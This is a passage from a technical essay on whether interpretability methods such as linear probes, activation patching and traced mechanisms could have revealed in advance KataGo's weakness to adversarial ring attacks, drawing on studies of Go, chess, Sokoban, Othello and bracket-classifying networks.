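M4 and K15 are compatible with all of these faults, because any of them could change the predicted winner. Someone looking for the fault with a liberty probe might find a corrupted count, but the probe's readings would look normal if the network counts correctly and misuses a ring signal.

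### The missing intervention

Wang and colleagues suggest layer 26 as a possible place for interventions, but they observed the activations without changing any. In a very small first experiment, a researcher could copy the activations at M4, K15 or both from the broken ring's run into the closed ring's run, and then do the reverse. Three pairs would take 18 modified runs.

The researcher should look at the value and ownership outputs separately. If the channels carry only the lead, copying them might change the predicted winner while the ownership output still shows the ring surviving. If they carry the network's judgement of whether the ring survives, the ownership prediction for its stones should change too.

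Haoxing Du (2023) had already used this method on Leela Zero. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* examines how that network judges ladders, and specifically how it responds to a stone that would let the defender escape. Du measured the effect of each copy on the probability of the next ladder move. For rings, the same formula could use the ownership output *y*, averaged over the ring's stones:

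$$E = \frac{y_{\text{patched}} - y_{\text{closed}}}{y_{\text{broken}} - y_{\text{closed}}}$$

An effect of 0 means the copy did not change the prediction, and 1 means it accounts for the entire difference between the predictions for the two boards. If the network predicts 0.9 for the closed ring and −0.7 for the broken one, and the copy lowers the first prediction to 0.1, the effect is 0.5.

Du found one channel with an effect of 79.9 percent when copied in the first five layers. But when Du moved a stone to remove the ladder, the channel's activations stayed nearly the same. A channel can therefore be crucial to judging ladders without detecting them. Even a large effect for M4 or K15 wouldn't prove that they detect rings.

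Copying whole channels also can't separate a corrupted count from a ring signal, because both may differ between the boards and a single channel may carry both. The researcher would first have to learn how the network represents the count in groups without rings. For example, they could take many branching groups, add eyes one at a time, and find the pattern of activations that changes with the number of eyes. They would then take a closed ring with one eye and set only this pattern to its usual value for one eye.

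Researchers could find a ring signal by looking for a pattern that distinguishes closed rings from broken ones when the count pattern is the same, and then remove only that signal. The results should depend on what is wrong with the network.

| What is wrong | Correct only the count | Remove only the ring signal | Repeat on other kinds of ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted count | Network predicts capture | Little change | Same result |
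| Ring detected but used wrongly | Little change | Network predicts capture | Same result |
| No general ring feature | Varies with the ring | Varies with the ring | The change that worked on one ring often fails on others |

This picture is simplified, and a real network could have more than one of these problems. The adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained would provide many different rings for the last column. The researcher would also need to check that the network still predicts survival for groups with two real eyes when the same changes are made, and that random changes of the same size don't have the same effect. Otherwise, the changes may just be damaging the network until it stops predicting that anything will survive.

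In a comment on Du's article, Wu recommends studying eyes before liberties. He expects the network to track something less exact than the literal number of liberties, such as how many moves the opponent would realistically need to capture the group. For example, a group might have two liberties, one of which is an eye and the other a point where the opponent can't safely play without first making a connection. The capture then takes three moves, so the useful count is three. This count may also depend on a ko or on which enemy group is in the race.

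Eyes are simpler because the network only needs to count to two, and the effect of an overcount depends much less on nearby groups. Wu adds that exactly the same error seemed to occur with eyes in his own tests of the outputs.

### Later work on the activations

After publishing the attack, Wang's team said it planned to study the mechanism inside the network. Since then, nobody seems to have published such a study or any causal test of M4 and K15.

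In early 2023, Du mentioned an earlier attempt at a related problem in a comment on *Go has been un-solved* (later retitled *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*). A group in a programme at Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Du had worked, had looked into liberty counting but "didn't get very far". Du had not studied the ring attack, but thought getting a rough idea of why it works was probably not that hard.

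That may have been optimistic. Du's ladder study was easier because the network's judgement of ladders passes mostly through one channel in the first five layers. To judge a ring, the network must combine information from points much farther apart. On a ring of 40 stones, information takes about ten blocks to travel along the stones to the far side, and many more channels could be involved by then.

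Leela Zero might still be a better network to study first than KataGo. Du chose it partly because KataGo receives ladders and liberty counts as inputs, which makes it harder to study how a network computes them. Leela Zero has to compute both, and it also misjudges rings.

The closest later work is by Ju and colleagues, who examined attention maps from their network of convolutional and transformer blocks. An attention map shows how strongly one point on the board draws on information from each of the others. The positions they examined came from two games, one with a ring and one with a ladder. One map highlighted only the white stones that survive to the end of the game, even though these were spread across the board.

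This suggests that the network uses attention to gather information about living groups. But Ju and colleagues picked their examples from 12 attention heads, each of which produces its own map, and they didn't alter any of the heads to see whether the network's judgement of the ring would change. The probe they trained on the same network was for ladders, not rings.

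## What probes could have measured

The tools for a probe study of KataGo existed about a year before the ring attack. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained probes for more than a hundred human concepts on the chess network of DeepMind's superhuman program AlphaZero. Nobody seems to have published a similar study of liberties or eyes in KataGo. If KataGo miscounts around rings, probes could have exposed the error in 2021, but the usual way of scoring them would have hidden it.

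### How to train and score a probe

Each block of AlphaZero's chess network outputs 16,384 activations. Call this list of numbers *z*, and let *c* be the true value of some concept in the same position, such as the number of pieces under threat. A linear probe predicts *c* by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding everything up:

$$\hat{c} = w \cdot z + b$$

Training chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* that minimize

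$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} (\hat{c}_n - c_n)^2 + \lambda \left( \sum_i |w_i| + |b| \right)$$

over *N* positions. The first term is the average squared error. The second penalizes large weights and pushes most of them to zero, so the probe has to get by with a small part of the layer. For a yes-or-no concept, a further function squeezes the prediction into the range from 0 to 1. The game network itself doesn't change during any of this.

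McGrath and colleagues scored the probes on positions they had kept out of the training, using

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (c - \hat{c})^2}{\sum (c - \bar{c})^2}$$

where *c̄* is the average value of the concept. Suppose three groups have 4, 6 and 8 liberties and the probe predicts 5, 6 and 7. The squared errors add up to 2, and the squared distances from the average add up to 8, so *r*² is 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples and rescaled the accuracy so that guessing scores 0.

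They also trained the same kind of probe directly on the network's input. No layer can contain information about the position that the input lacks, so if a probe does better on block 10 than on the input, the network has put the information into a form that a simple formula can use.

For KataGo, this method should be changed so that a probe for liberties uses the same 256 weights, one per channel, at every point of the board. A probe with separate weights for each point of a 19 by 19 board would have 92,416 weights per block, and the penalty might leave it with nonzero weights only where groups often stand. McGrath and colleagues describe this problem for a probe that detects whether a queen can be captured.

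### What probes had found in game networks

In chess, probes applied after ten blocks could predict the overall evaluation by Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, with an *r*² above 0.75. Some concepts, including threats, were easiest to read in an early block and much harder to read later. A study of KataGo would have to test every block, because a count of liberties could disappear once the network had used it.

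In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) used about 10,000 Go games with comments by volunteer reviewers to train probes to predict which Go terms a comment would mention. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a position with the term above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. On ELF OpenGo, the probes scored 0.86 for "ko" and 0.73 for both "atari" and "eye". Comments are noisy labels, since a reviewer rarely points out an eye that both players can see. When the researchers instead used simple rules to label cuts, eyes, ladders and walls from the board itself, the average score rose to 0.98.

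Wu found that ELF OpenGo, among other programs, misjudges rings badly, yet it had nearly perfect scores on a test that included eyes. Recognizing an empty point surrounded by stones of one colour is much easier than judging whether a whole group lives, so anyone who took the 0.98 as a sign that the network understood eyes would have been badly misled.

The study that came closest to finding a weakness was about Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) built 2,500 boards for each of nine concepts instead of taking positions from games. As a control, they shuffled the cells of every board in the same random way, which kept all the information but destroyed the geometry. They then subtracted the probe's accuracy on the shuffled boards from its accuracy on the real ones.

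Lovering and colleagues also built boards that their Hex program could win only by using a particular concept. The program learned to pass these tests for every concept that helps a player connect. It did worse with dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them. This concept was also harder to detect with probes, and the fully trained program still played into dead cells in a quarter of the tests. The mistake was harmless because it only wasted moves. Lovering and colleagues noted that somebody could exploit a program that handles a concept badly, and Tomlin and colleagues suggested using their own method to expose weaknesses. The idea of finding weaknesses through internal analysis therefore existed in 2022, but neither team tried it on a dangerous flaw.

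A probe can score poorly because the researcher has chosen the wrong version of a concept, as work on Othello showed. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of Othello moves and tried to read the board from its activations. Linear probes did poorly when the labels were "black" and "white", although more complicated probes succeeded. The following year, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes worked very well when the labels were "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move.

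More recent studies often add a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Nobody has to name the features in advance. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation*, used both probes and autoencoders on small language models they trained to play tic-tac-toe. Probes distinguished legal boards from impossible ones perfectly in every layer, yet the models played ordinary moves on the impossible boards. With the autoencoders, they found that training made the stage of the game stand out about eight times more strongly in the middle of the best model, while the symmetries of the board hardly showed up there.

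Nagar and Tan didn't test which method finds a given flaw sooner, so their results don't show which would have been better for KataGo. But their impossible boards suggest that a probe might distinguish closed rings from open ones perfectly in a network that still misjudges them.

### Choosing a target in KataGo

The obvious target for a probe is the literal number of liberties a group has. A short program can count them exactly in any position by starting at one stone, following the stones connected to it, and recording the empty points next to them. However, Wu's input already marks groups with one, two or three liberties, and those marks may survive for many layers because each block adds its results to what it received. A probe for whether a group is in atari could score almost perfectly by reading the marks. A useful test would have to use groups with at least four liberties, where the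 network must compute the count itself.

Miscounted eyes would do more harm than miscounted liberties, but eyes are hard to label. In the interview with Go Magic, Wu describes a common rule of thumb: an eye is false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. He adds that the rule breaks down for groups in a loop, such as this two-headed dragon in the middle of a board, where X is Black:

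```
4  O X X X X X X O
3  X X O O O O X X
2  X . X O . X . X
1  O X X X X X X O
   a b c d e f g h
```

The eyes are at b2 and g2. White holds two of the diagonal points around each, so the rule calls both eyes false. But White can never play at either point. A white stone at b2 would have no liberties and would capture nothing, because all the black stones around it also have a liberty at g2. The same is true the other way round. (Black could also capture the five white stones inside by playing e2, but doesn't need to.)

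A researcher who used this rule to label eyes would have mislabeled rings, and a network that had learned the same rule would have scored perfectly against those labels. The rule also can't fully explain the attack. It treats a living ring as dead, whereas the attack worked because KataGo treated dying rings as alive.

In 1976, David Benson published an exact algorithm for finding groups that survive even if the opponent moves any number of times in a row. It starts with all of Black's groups and the areas they enclose. An area is vital to a group if every empty point in it is a liberty of that group. The algorithm discards any group with fewer than two vital areas, then any area that touches a discarded group, and repeats this until nothing changes. In the diagram, the black stones form two groups, and both eyes are vital to both groups, so the algorithm correctly keeps them.

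KataGo uses a version of Benson's algorithm to mark safe areas in its input, so a probe for unconditional life would succeed trivially. Most groups in a real game are not unconditionally alive. They live only if their owner answers threats, or die only if the opponent attacks correctly, and the algorithm can't distinguish the two cases.

A third possible target is the number of moves the opponent would really need to capture a group (its fighting liberties), which Wu expects the network to track. In the interview, he mentions further complications, such as liberties shared by both sides and races among three or four groups. Large eyes also add moves. A five-point eye normally takes eight moves to fill, because the defender keeps capturing the stones inside. Exact labels would require an exhaustive search, which is practical only for small artificial races.

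The last target is whether the group survives. The ownership output already gives KataGo's prediction, so a probe would mainly show at which block the prediction forms. In RobertJasiek's thread, Wu recalls doing something similar without probes, using small networks he had trained with too few layers for information to cross the board. In a large group with two eyes, the ownership output rated the stones near the eyes as alive but gave less certain predictions for stones farther along the group, which showed him how far information about the eyes had spread.

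| Target | Source of exact labels | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Liberties | A short counting program, for any position | Input already marks counts up to three |
| Eyes | Benson's algorithm, for unconditional life only | Simple rules mislabel rings |
| Fighting liberties | Exhaustive search of small races | Too complicated for most real positions |
| Survival | Exhaustive search, plus Benson's algorithm for the safest groups | Ownership output already predicts it |

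Labeling survival by which groups were still on the board at the end of KataGo's self-play games would mark a weak ring as "alive" if neither side had attacked it. A probe trained on these labels would therefore reproduce the network's errors about such groups.

Literal liberties would probably have been the best probe target in 2021, even if the network tracks something slightly different, because no other target has exact labels for every position in millions of existing games.

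### Why a random test would miss the rings

Suppose a researcher samples 10,000 games, takes one position from each, and tests whether a probe can tell if a large group has more than six liberties. Wu estimates that less than 0.1 percent of games contain a large, vulnerable ring, so the sample would include at most about ten such games. A probe that got 95 percent of ordinary positions right and every ring wrong would still be about 94.9 percent accurate overall.

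Nobody would notice. With 10,000 positions, the standard error of the accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0022$$

or about 0.2 percentage points, twice the size of the drop. The real drop would be even smaller, because a ring takes many moves to build and wouldn't be on the board in every position sampled from its game.

Balancing the examples, as McGrath and colleagues did, helps only if the researcher balances them on the relevant property. A test set with equal numbers of groups above and below six liberties would still contain almost no rings.

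Ten rings are still enough if someone scores them separately. A probe with a 5 percent error rate would get all ten wrong by chance about once in ten trillion tries. More rings were also available in the data Wu had published from KataGo's 2019 run. At a rate of 0.1 percent, about 4,200 of the run's 4.2 million games would contain a vulnerable ring. A program could have found them, but its author would have had to think of looking for rings.

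### Looking at the worst errors

Researchers could also have found the rings without suspecting them, by examining the positions where a probe was most wrong. McGrath and colleagues did this in chess, taking the worst 0.05 percent of errors from their probe for Stockfish's evaluation. In 12 of these positions, the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish searches through exchanges before applying its evaluation formula, so the formula doesn't need to account for such captures, but AlphaZero's network does. The researchers hadn't been looking for queen captures, and they found this pattern in the first concept and network block they tried.

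Suppose someone had done the same with a liberty probe on KataGo. With 30,000 test positions, the worst 0.05 percent would be 15 boards. If rings appeared in 0.1 percent of the positions, 30 boards would have them, and if the network overcounted their liberties by more than it miscounted anything else, all 15 of the worst boards would show rings. Even if rings appeared only a quarter as often, about half of the 15 would show them. A Go player looking through the boards would have a good chance of spotting the pattern. The probe's errors would also show that the counts were too high.

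Rings are so rare that they would hardly affect the probe's training either. If the probe were trained on many rings, it might learn to correct for the network's overcount, which would hide the error in the results.

This would have met the standard for an advance warning. The researcher would only have needed to suspect that liberties were worth measuring, as Wu's early findings about large groups already suggested.

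The search might still have failed. The biggest errors might come from huge, safe groups, whose exact liberty count doesn't matter. The researcher could limit the list to groups with between four and ten liberties, where a miscount can decide a capturing race. Long snaking groups might also produce large errors and crowd the rings out of the list. And if KataGo counts liberties correctly but has learned that rings are safe, the list would contain no useful pattern.

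### Training on branches and testing on rings

A more direct test would train the probe only on groups that branch like a tree. The researcher could generate several thousand of these, with between 4 and 15 liberties and a wide range of lengths, and place them in otherwise ordinary positions. Then the researcher would test the probe on new branching groups, closed rings, and the same rings with one link broken. Each broken ring should have the same number of liberties as its closed partner. The quantity of interest is the average error on closed rings minus the average error on broken ones:

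$$B = \overline{(\hat{c} - c)}_{\text{closed}} - \overline{(\hat{c} - c)}_{\text{broken}}$$

For example, if every ring has 8 liberties, and the probe predicts an average of 8.3 for the broken rings and 15.1 for the closed ones, *B* is 6.8. The sign of the errors matters, because a probe that was equally wrong in both directions would not show whether KataGo overrates rings. The next step is to compare the probe with the ownership output on the same boards.

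| Liberty probe on closed rings | Ownership output | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Too high | Too confident | KataGo may overrate rings because it overcounts |
| Correct | Too confident | The fault lies outside the count |
| Too high | Correct | The overcount does little harm, or the network doesn't use it |
| Wrong in both directions | Too confident | The probe doesn't work on rings, and the cause remains unknown |

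The test would take little compute. It would need one network evaluation for each of ten thousand boards, and fitting 256 weights takes seconds. Lovering and colleagues used about 24 hours on one graphics processor for all their Hex experiments, far less compute than it took to train even the early version of the ring adversary.

But a researcher would have had to choose to leave out loops. They could have held back long groups, groups along the edge, groups with many branches or groups surrounding enemy stones, and the last might have included loops by accident. Trying ten such properties in turn would have been quite feasible. The theory of repeated counting would have given a specific reason to try loops.

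Once the ring boards exist, the ownership output already shows that KataGo overrates them. The probe can explain the mistake, which might help predict other shapes that cause it. The list of worst errors seems a more promising way to discover the weakness, because it works on ordinary games in which nobody knows the correct fate of every group.

### What a probe's score doesn't prove

A complex enough probe can learn to compute liberties itself from the positions of the stones, so a high score is only weak evidence that the network computes them. Using a linear probe reduces this problem. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network also helps by giving a baseline score, because even random layers mix information from neighbouring points in ways that a probe can use.

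A probe can also detect something that usually accompanies the concept instead of the concept itself. Large groups tend to have more liberties, and players who are ahead tend to have stronger groups, so a probe trained to detect liberties could be detecting group size or who is ahead. Similarly, a probe trained to recognize closed rings might rely on channels M4 and K15 when these encode only the predicted winner. Testing on new positions from the same games doesn't solve this, because the same correlations will hold there. The researcher has to build positions that break these correlations, such as small groups with many liberties in lost games.

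A high value of *B* could therefore have a cause other than miscounted liberties. Suppose the probe tracks a general signal for "strong group", which rises with the number of liberties. If KataGo rates rings as safe for some other reason, the signal will be high on rings, and the probe's estimate of liberties will be too high even though the network's own count is correct. The warning that KataGo overrates rings would still be right, but miscounting would not be the reason.

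Finally, the network may not use the information a probe finds. The tic-tac-toe models did not use the information about impossible boards that probes could read from them, and neither the chess study nor the Hex study tested whether changing a concept's activations changed the program's play. McGrath and colleagues point out that such tests are difficult because concepts are entangled. If a queen is shielding its king, for instance, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king. Changing the activations directly avoids this problem, but it can produce combinations of activations that never occur in real games and make the network's output meaningless.

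Some of this matters less for an advance warning, because a probe that works for the wrong reason can still lead someone to the positions where the network fails. But a researcher who wants to repair the network, or to predict which ring will beat it next, needs to know what it computes.

### Whether KataGo has the concept of a liberty

After the attack, people disagreed about why KataGo got something so basic wrong and what that meant. Gary Marcus, in *David beats Go-liath*, took it as a reminder that "deep" learning refers to the number of layers in a network and doesn't imply conceptual depth. The essay *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* was less certain. Its author had been sure that strong Go programs would learn liberties and living groups robustly. The essay suggested that KataGo might almost have these concepts, with one or two bugs that more training could fix, or might have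 so many small errors that a new attack would always be possible.

In the thread about Pelrine's wins, RobertJasiek asked how anyone could know, without reverse-engineering the network, that it represented groups at all. Wu agreed that his account wasn't proven, but defended it mostly with his tests of the ownership output.

Some of this disagreement is about what it means for a network to have a concept of something. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) collects several conditions. Some internal signal should respond to the thing in its many forms, respond more strongly to it than to anything else, and affect what the network does. It should also be possible for the signal to be mistaken. On one view the paper discusses, a signal gets its meaning from what training selected it to do, so it is mistaken when it fails to do that.

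This view is hard to apply to KataGo. Wu's two candidate concepts, a true count of liberties and a running sum along the stones, almost always give the same number in ordinary games, so training selected for both. If the signal represents the true count, KataGo misapplies the concept of a liberty to rings, but if it represents the running sum, KataGo correctly applies a concept that humans don't use. No probe could show which description is right, because both predict the same activations.

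The essay's question of whether there is one bug or many is easier to test. A researcher could train a liberty probe on ordinary groups and run it on dozens of unusual shapes, including spirals, combs, rings, and groups joined by bamboo joints. If the readings are wrong only on rings, KataGo has a nearly correct count with a specific fault. If they are wrong on many unrelated shapes, it has probably learned a collection of rules for familiar cases.

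The evidence, which comes only from games and outputs, suggests that the nearly correct count is more likely for the network that Wang and colleagues attacked. KataGo wins ordinary capturing races against the best players in the world, and Wu's edits removed the error just by opening the ring. The later networks look more like a collection of rules, since they learned to handle one kind of ring after another and still lost to the next.

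## Traced mechanisms that revealed failures in other game networks

A probe can show that a network contains a number, but not how the network computes it. If researchers knew the method, they could look for positions where it fails. They have traced parts of such methods in networks that play Sokoban, Go, chess and Othello, mostly to explain behaviour that was already known. In a few cases, including one involving a Go network, researchers looked inside the network first and correctly predicted something new about its behaviour.

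### How activation patching works

Researchers usually begin with activation patching. They run the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, copy a small part of the activations from the second run into the first, and measure how much the output changes. They repeat this for each part of interest to map where the difference between the inputs matters. A refinement called path patching copies only what one part of the network passes to another, so it also shows which route the information takes.

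Tracing needs two inputs with different outputs, so the researcher must already have some behaviour to explain. It can lead to an unknown failure only indirectly. The researcher works out how the network handles cases in which it does well, then looks for cases where that approach can't work.

### A Sokoban network whose plans fade

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull, so one careless push can make the level unsolvable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how one small network plans its pushes. Adam Gleave, one of the team, had also worked on the KataGo attack.

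The network is recurrent, which means that it keeps activations from one move to the next. Before each move it runs through the same three convolutional layers three times. Each layer has 32 channels, and the team looked through all 96 by hand. They found that 59 of them hold parts of the plan, almost as a person might draw it. A high value on a square in a "down" channel, for example, means that the network intends to push a box down from that square. Here is part of a level in which box B has to reach target T, with simplified channel values:

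```
Level        "Down" channel    "Right" channel

B . .        1 0 0             0 0 0
. . .        1 0 0             0 0 0
. . T        0 0 0             1 1 0
```

To build this plan, the network first marks a few squares next to the box and the target. Its kernels (the small grids of weights that a convolution applies at every square) then extend the plan one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Weaker kernels let the plan turn corners. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it so that another path can replace it. When two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

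To check their labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the values the channels carried over from the previous step. Erasing the 59 plan channels lowered the rate of solved levels by 57.6 percent, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 percent. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels still lowered it by 41.3 percent, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels. The team also changed the network's move in 88.1 percent of attempts by editing the channels for box and player movements.

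The network was trained only on levels of 10 by 10 squares, and its output layers accept no other size. In an earlier study of the same network, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) replaced those layers with a small probe for the next move, which works on a grid of any size. The altered network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions. It also solved simple zigzag levels on grids up to 15 by 15, but failed on those of 16 by 16 or larger, however much extra computation it got.

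The 2025 study explains why. On a 40 by 40 level, the values in the plan channels weakened as the plan grew, and the plan couldn't extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. Suppose that each extension keeps a fraction *g* of the previous value. After *k* squares, the value is

$$a_k = g^k a_0$$

If *g* were 0.8, a value made up for illustration, 17 percent of the signal would remain after 8 squares, the width of the playable area in the training levels, and 3.5 percent would remain after 15. The training levels did not require weights strong enough for longer distances. Raising the weights by 20 percent would raise *g* to 0.96 and leave 54 percent of the signal after 15 squares.

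Taufeeque and colleagues made this kind of change to the real network. When they multiplied the weights that update and maintain its memory by 1.2, it solved the zigzags up to 25 by 25 and a more complicated 40 by 40 level that it had previously failed. The plan still faded on much larger levels. The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40 by 40 level as 1.4, but its appendix gives 1.2 and shows that at 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop and the values elsewhere changed chaotically.

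So the researchers knew about the failure before they knew the mechanism. They based the repair on the mechanism, but found the right weights partly by trial and error. They also tried scaling all the weights, or only the kernels of the plan channels, and neither worked as well. The repair is still good evidence for their explanation, because the plan stopped fading on a level that the network then solved.

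Someone could have used the explanation to predict where the signal would vanish, by measuring on small levels how much of it survives each square. Nobody seems to have done this, and there was little need, since larger levels are an obvious test for a network that has only seen small ones. It was much less obvious to test KataGo on large rings.

The mechanism did lead to one correct prediction. The network normally pushes a box along the shortest path, but Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that it takes whichever plan connects the box to the target first. To test this, they wrote two unfinished plans into its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When they left the longer plan three squares short, it chose the shorter one. They had predicted an odd choice, but only on one level and with plans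 they had to plant themselves.

Even this unusually detailed account has gaps. The team couldn't label 21 of the 96 channels. Moving the player by one square or slightly changing an obstacle sometimes changes the network's plan for no reason the team could find, and an attacker would look for oddities like these.

### Ladders and passing in Leela Zero

Du's study of Leela Zero, *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, appeared in March 2023, a few months after the first attacks on KataGo. It tested the network on ladders, which are chases that end in capture unless one of the defender's stones stands in the path. Leela Zero evaluates simple ladders fairly well. On 50 pairs of boards, it gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of about 40 percent when the path was clear and about 3 percent when a stone blocked it.

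Du patched each of the 256 channels in every layer. Channel 118 accounts for 79.9 percent of the difference through just 1,805 numbers in the first five layers. The next most important channel reached 15.7 percent, and 104 channels had an effect of less than 1 percent. It is much less clear how the network produces the values in channel 118. Du traced them to 154 combinations of layer and channel, but together these reproduced only 31.5 percent of the difference between the boards. The analysis also covered only ladders running in one direction, and the network seems to have a separate channel for each of the other three.

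These findings explain something Leela Zero does well, and Du did not predict any ladder that it would misread. The findings do suggest one to test. Information can travel only about ten points in the first five layers, so if the network decided the outcome of every ladder in those layers, it would miss a blocking stone 15 points away. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* reports no such test, and later layers might well detect the stone.

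The policy output includes a probability for passing, which doesn't correspond to any point on the board. By reading the weights of the output layers, Du found that the network stores most of the information about passing along the top edge of the board. The pass probability also depends slightly on information stored elsewhere, especially in the third row from the bottom. Du therefore predicted, correctly, that the network would give passing a higher probability when its most promising moves lay in that row.

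To check this, Du built an artificial position and rotated it to get four boards that are equivalent under the rules of Go. Ordinary moves had essentially the same probabilities on all four. As predicted, passing was two to three times as likely on the board with the promising moves in the third row from the bottom as on the others.

This meets the standard for an advance warning because Du named a class of positions and the direction of the error without needing a lost game. The error is harmless, and Du calls the example fairly artificial. Du also thought the error would have been hard to discover any other way, which seems a little overstated. A tester who rotated boards and compared all the outputs would have seen it, though few people would have thought to look at the probability of passing.

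The forecast was possible because Leela Zero's output layers are simple enough for Du to trace a handful of weights directly to the result. KataGo's error with rings probably arises many layers before the output. Du suggested searching for a liberty-counting mechanism that would explain the ring attack, but this remains open.

### Correct answers that a chess network discards

The chess program Leela Chess Zero learns in much the same way as Leela Zero, but its network is a transformer that processes each square of the board as a separate unit. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) found that in some positions, the network represents good future moves and relies on these representations when it chooses its next move.

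For their patching experiments, Jenner's team changed each board slightly, for example by removing a piece. They chose changes that strongly affected this network but hardly affected a weaker one, because otherwise the results might mostly have reflected simple patterns that both networks recognize. Copying the activations on the square where the player would move after the opponent's reply had an unusually large effect.

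*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports traces of moves up to seven steps ahead, counting both players' moves. But the mechanism varies a lot with the type of position. One attention head is very important when the opponent immediately captures the piece that has just moved, and much less important otherwise. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studies a different network, which imitates human players of a chosen strength, and finds that deeper layers contribute more at higher strengths. A mechanism traced under one condition may therefore not hold under another.

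Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles that Leela Chess Zero gets wrong. They applied the network's own output layers to its activations after each of its 15 layers to see which move it would have chosen at that point. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network would have chosen the correct move at an intermediate layer but didn't in its final output. In 87.3 percent of them the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

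Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's experiments on these puzzles and found that the look-ahead was working normally: the future moves were present in the activations and still affected the output. But the late layers gave more and more weight to safe play. The team suspected that this preference was overriding the correct answer, so they adjusted the activations in one late layer to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then found the right move in 71.7 percent of the 8,648 puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved.

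The steering experiment confirmed a forecast about the cause of the errors, but the errors were already known. The puzzles come with solutions, so anyone could have sorted the failed puzzles by type and noticed the sacrifices. The outputs also contain a warning that can be detected without solutions, because in 97.0 percent of these puzzles, the value output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the policy output's move. This check wouldn't have exposed KataGo's problem with rings, because its value output is wrong about them too.

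Sandmann and colleagues conclude that finding such mechanisms isn't enough to predict a network's behaviour. A researcher also has to run the network on the positions in question. For example, someone who traced liberty counting in KataGo and found it correct even on rings still couldn't have concluded that KataGo evaluates rings well, because a later layer could override the count.

### Readable rules in an Othello network

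Researchers can easily compare what an Othello network has learned with the game's actual rules. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer that predicts legal moves with more than 99 percent accuracy. For each neuron (a single unit within a layer), they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board that predicts how active the neuron will be. In one layer, the trees predicted activity well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, with an *R*² above 0.7. A typical neuron becomes active when a particular diagonal makes a particular move legal.

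If these rules are right, switching off the neurons for one diagonal should make the network miss a move when that diagonal makes it legal, but not when a row does. Singh and colleagues tested this for all 60 squares on which a player can move. Away from the centre, the move's probability fell to less than 1 percent of its original value in 7.7 percent of the targeted cases and 0.76 percent of the controls. The tenfold difference supports the rules, but the network usually still gave the move a fair probability, so other parts of the network must also contribute.

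Singh's team predicted the effect of damaging the network, not an error by the intact network. A natural next step would be to look for extracted rules that differ from the rules of Othello, since each one would point to boards where the network might go wrong. The same approach could work in Go, but the team's decision trees were four questions deep, which would be far too shallow to describe a ring of 30 stones.

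### Forecasting behaviour on unseen data

In all these studies, researchers traced a mechanism, and any forecast was a by-product. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, made forecasting the goal. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Each training string was either properly nested, such as "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as "())". A network could therefore classify every training string correctly either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two totals. The methods disagree only on strings with equal totals but improper nesting, such as ")(", which never appeared in training.

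The team looked for attention heads that detect where more brackets have closed than opened. A network that only compares totals does not need to track this. Networks that had such heads on familiar strings were much more likely to reject the unfamiliar ones, as the nesting rule requires. Single-layer networks had no such heads and never learned the nesting rule. The team could also predict the behaviour of networks it had set aside for testing from attention patterns.

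The heads were a sign of what a network had learned, but they sometimes interfered with applying it. When Li and colleagues disabled attention patterns in networks with the most common type of head, the networks often followed the nesting rule better. Disabling attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, but often had a large effect on unfamiliar ones. So a test on ordinary data can make part of a network look unimportant when it matters a great deal on rare inputs.

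KataGo may similarly have been able to learn either of two ways of counting that agree in nearly all its training games. But Li's team knew both rules in advance and only had to predict which one each network would follow. Someone studying KataGo in 2021 would first have had to think of the alternatives. The bracket experiment shows how easily a researcher could miss one. Some of the single-layer networks classified unfamiliar strings, but not familiar ones, only by their first symbol, and the team found that group by comparing the networks' answers.

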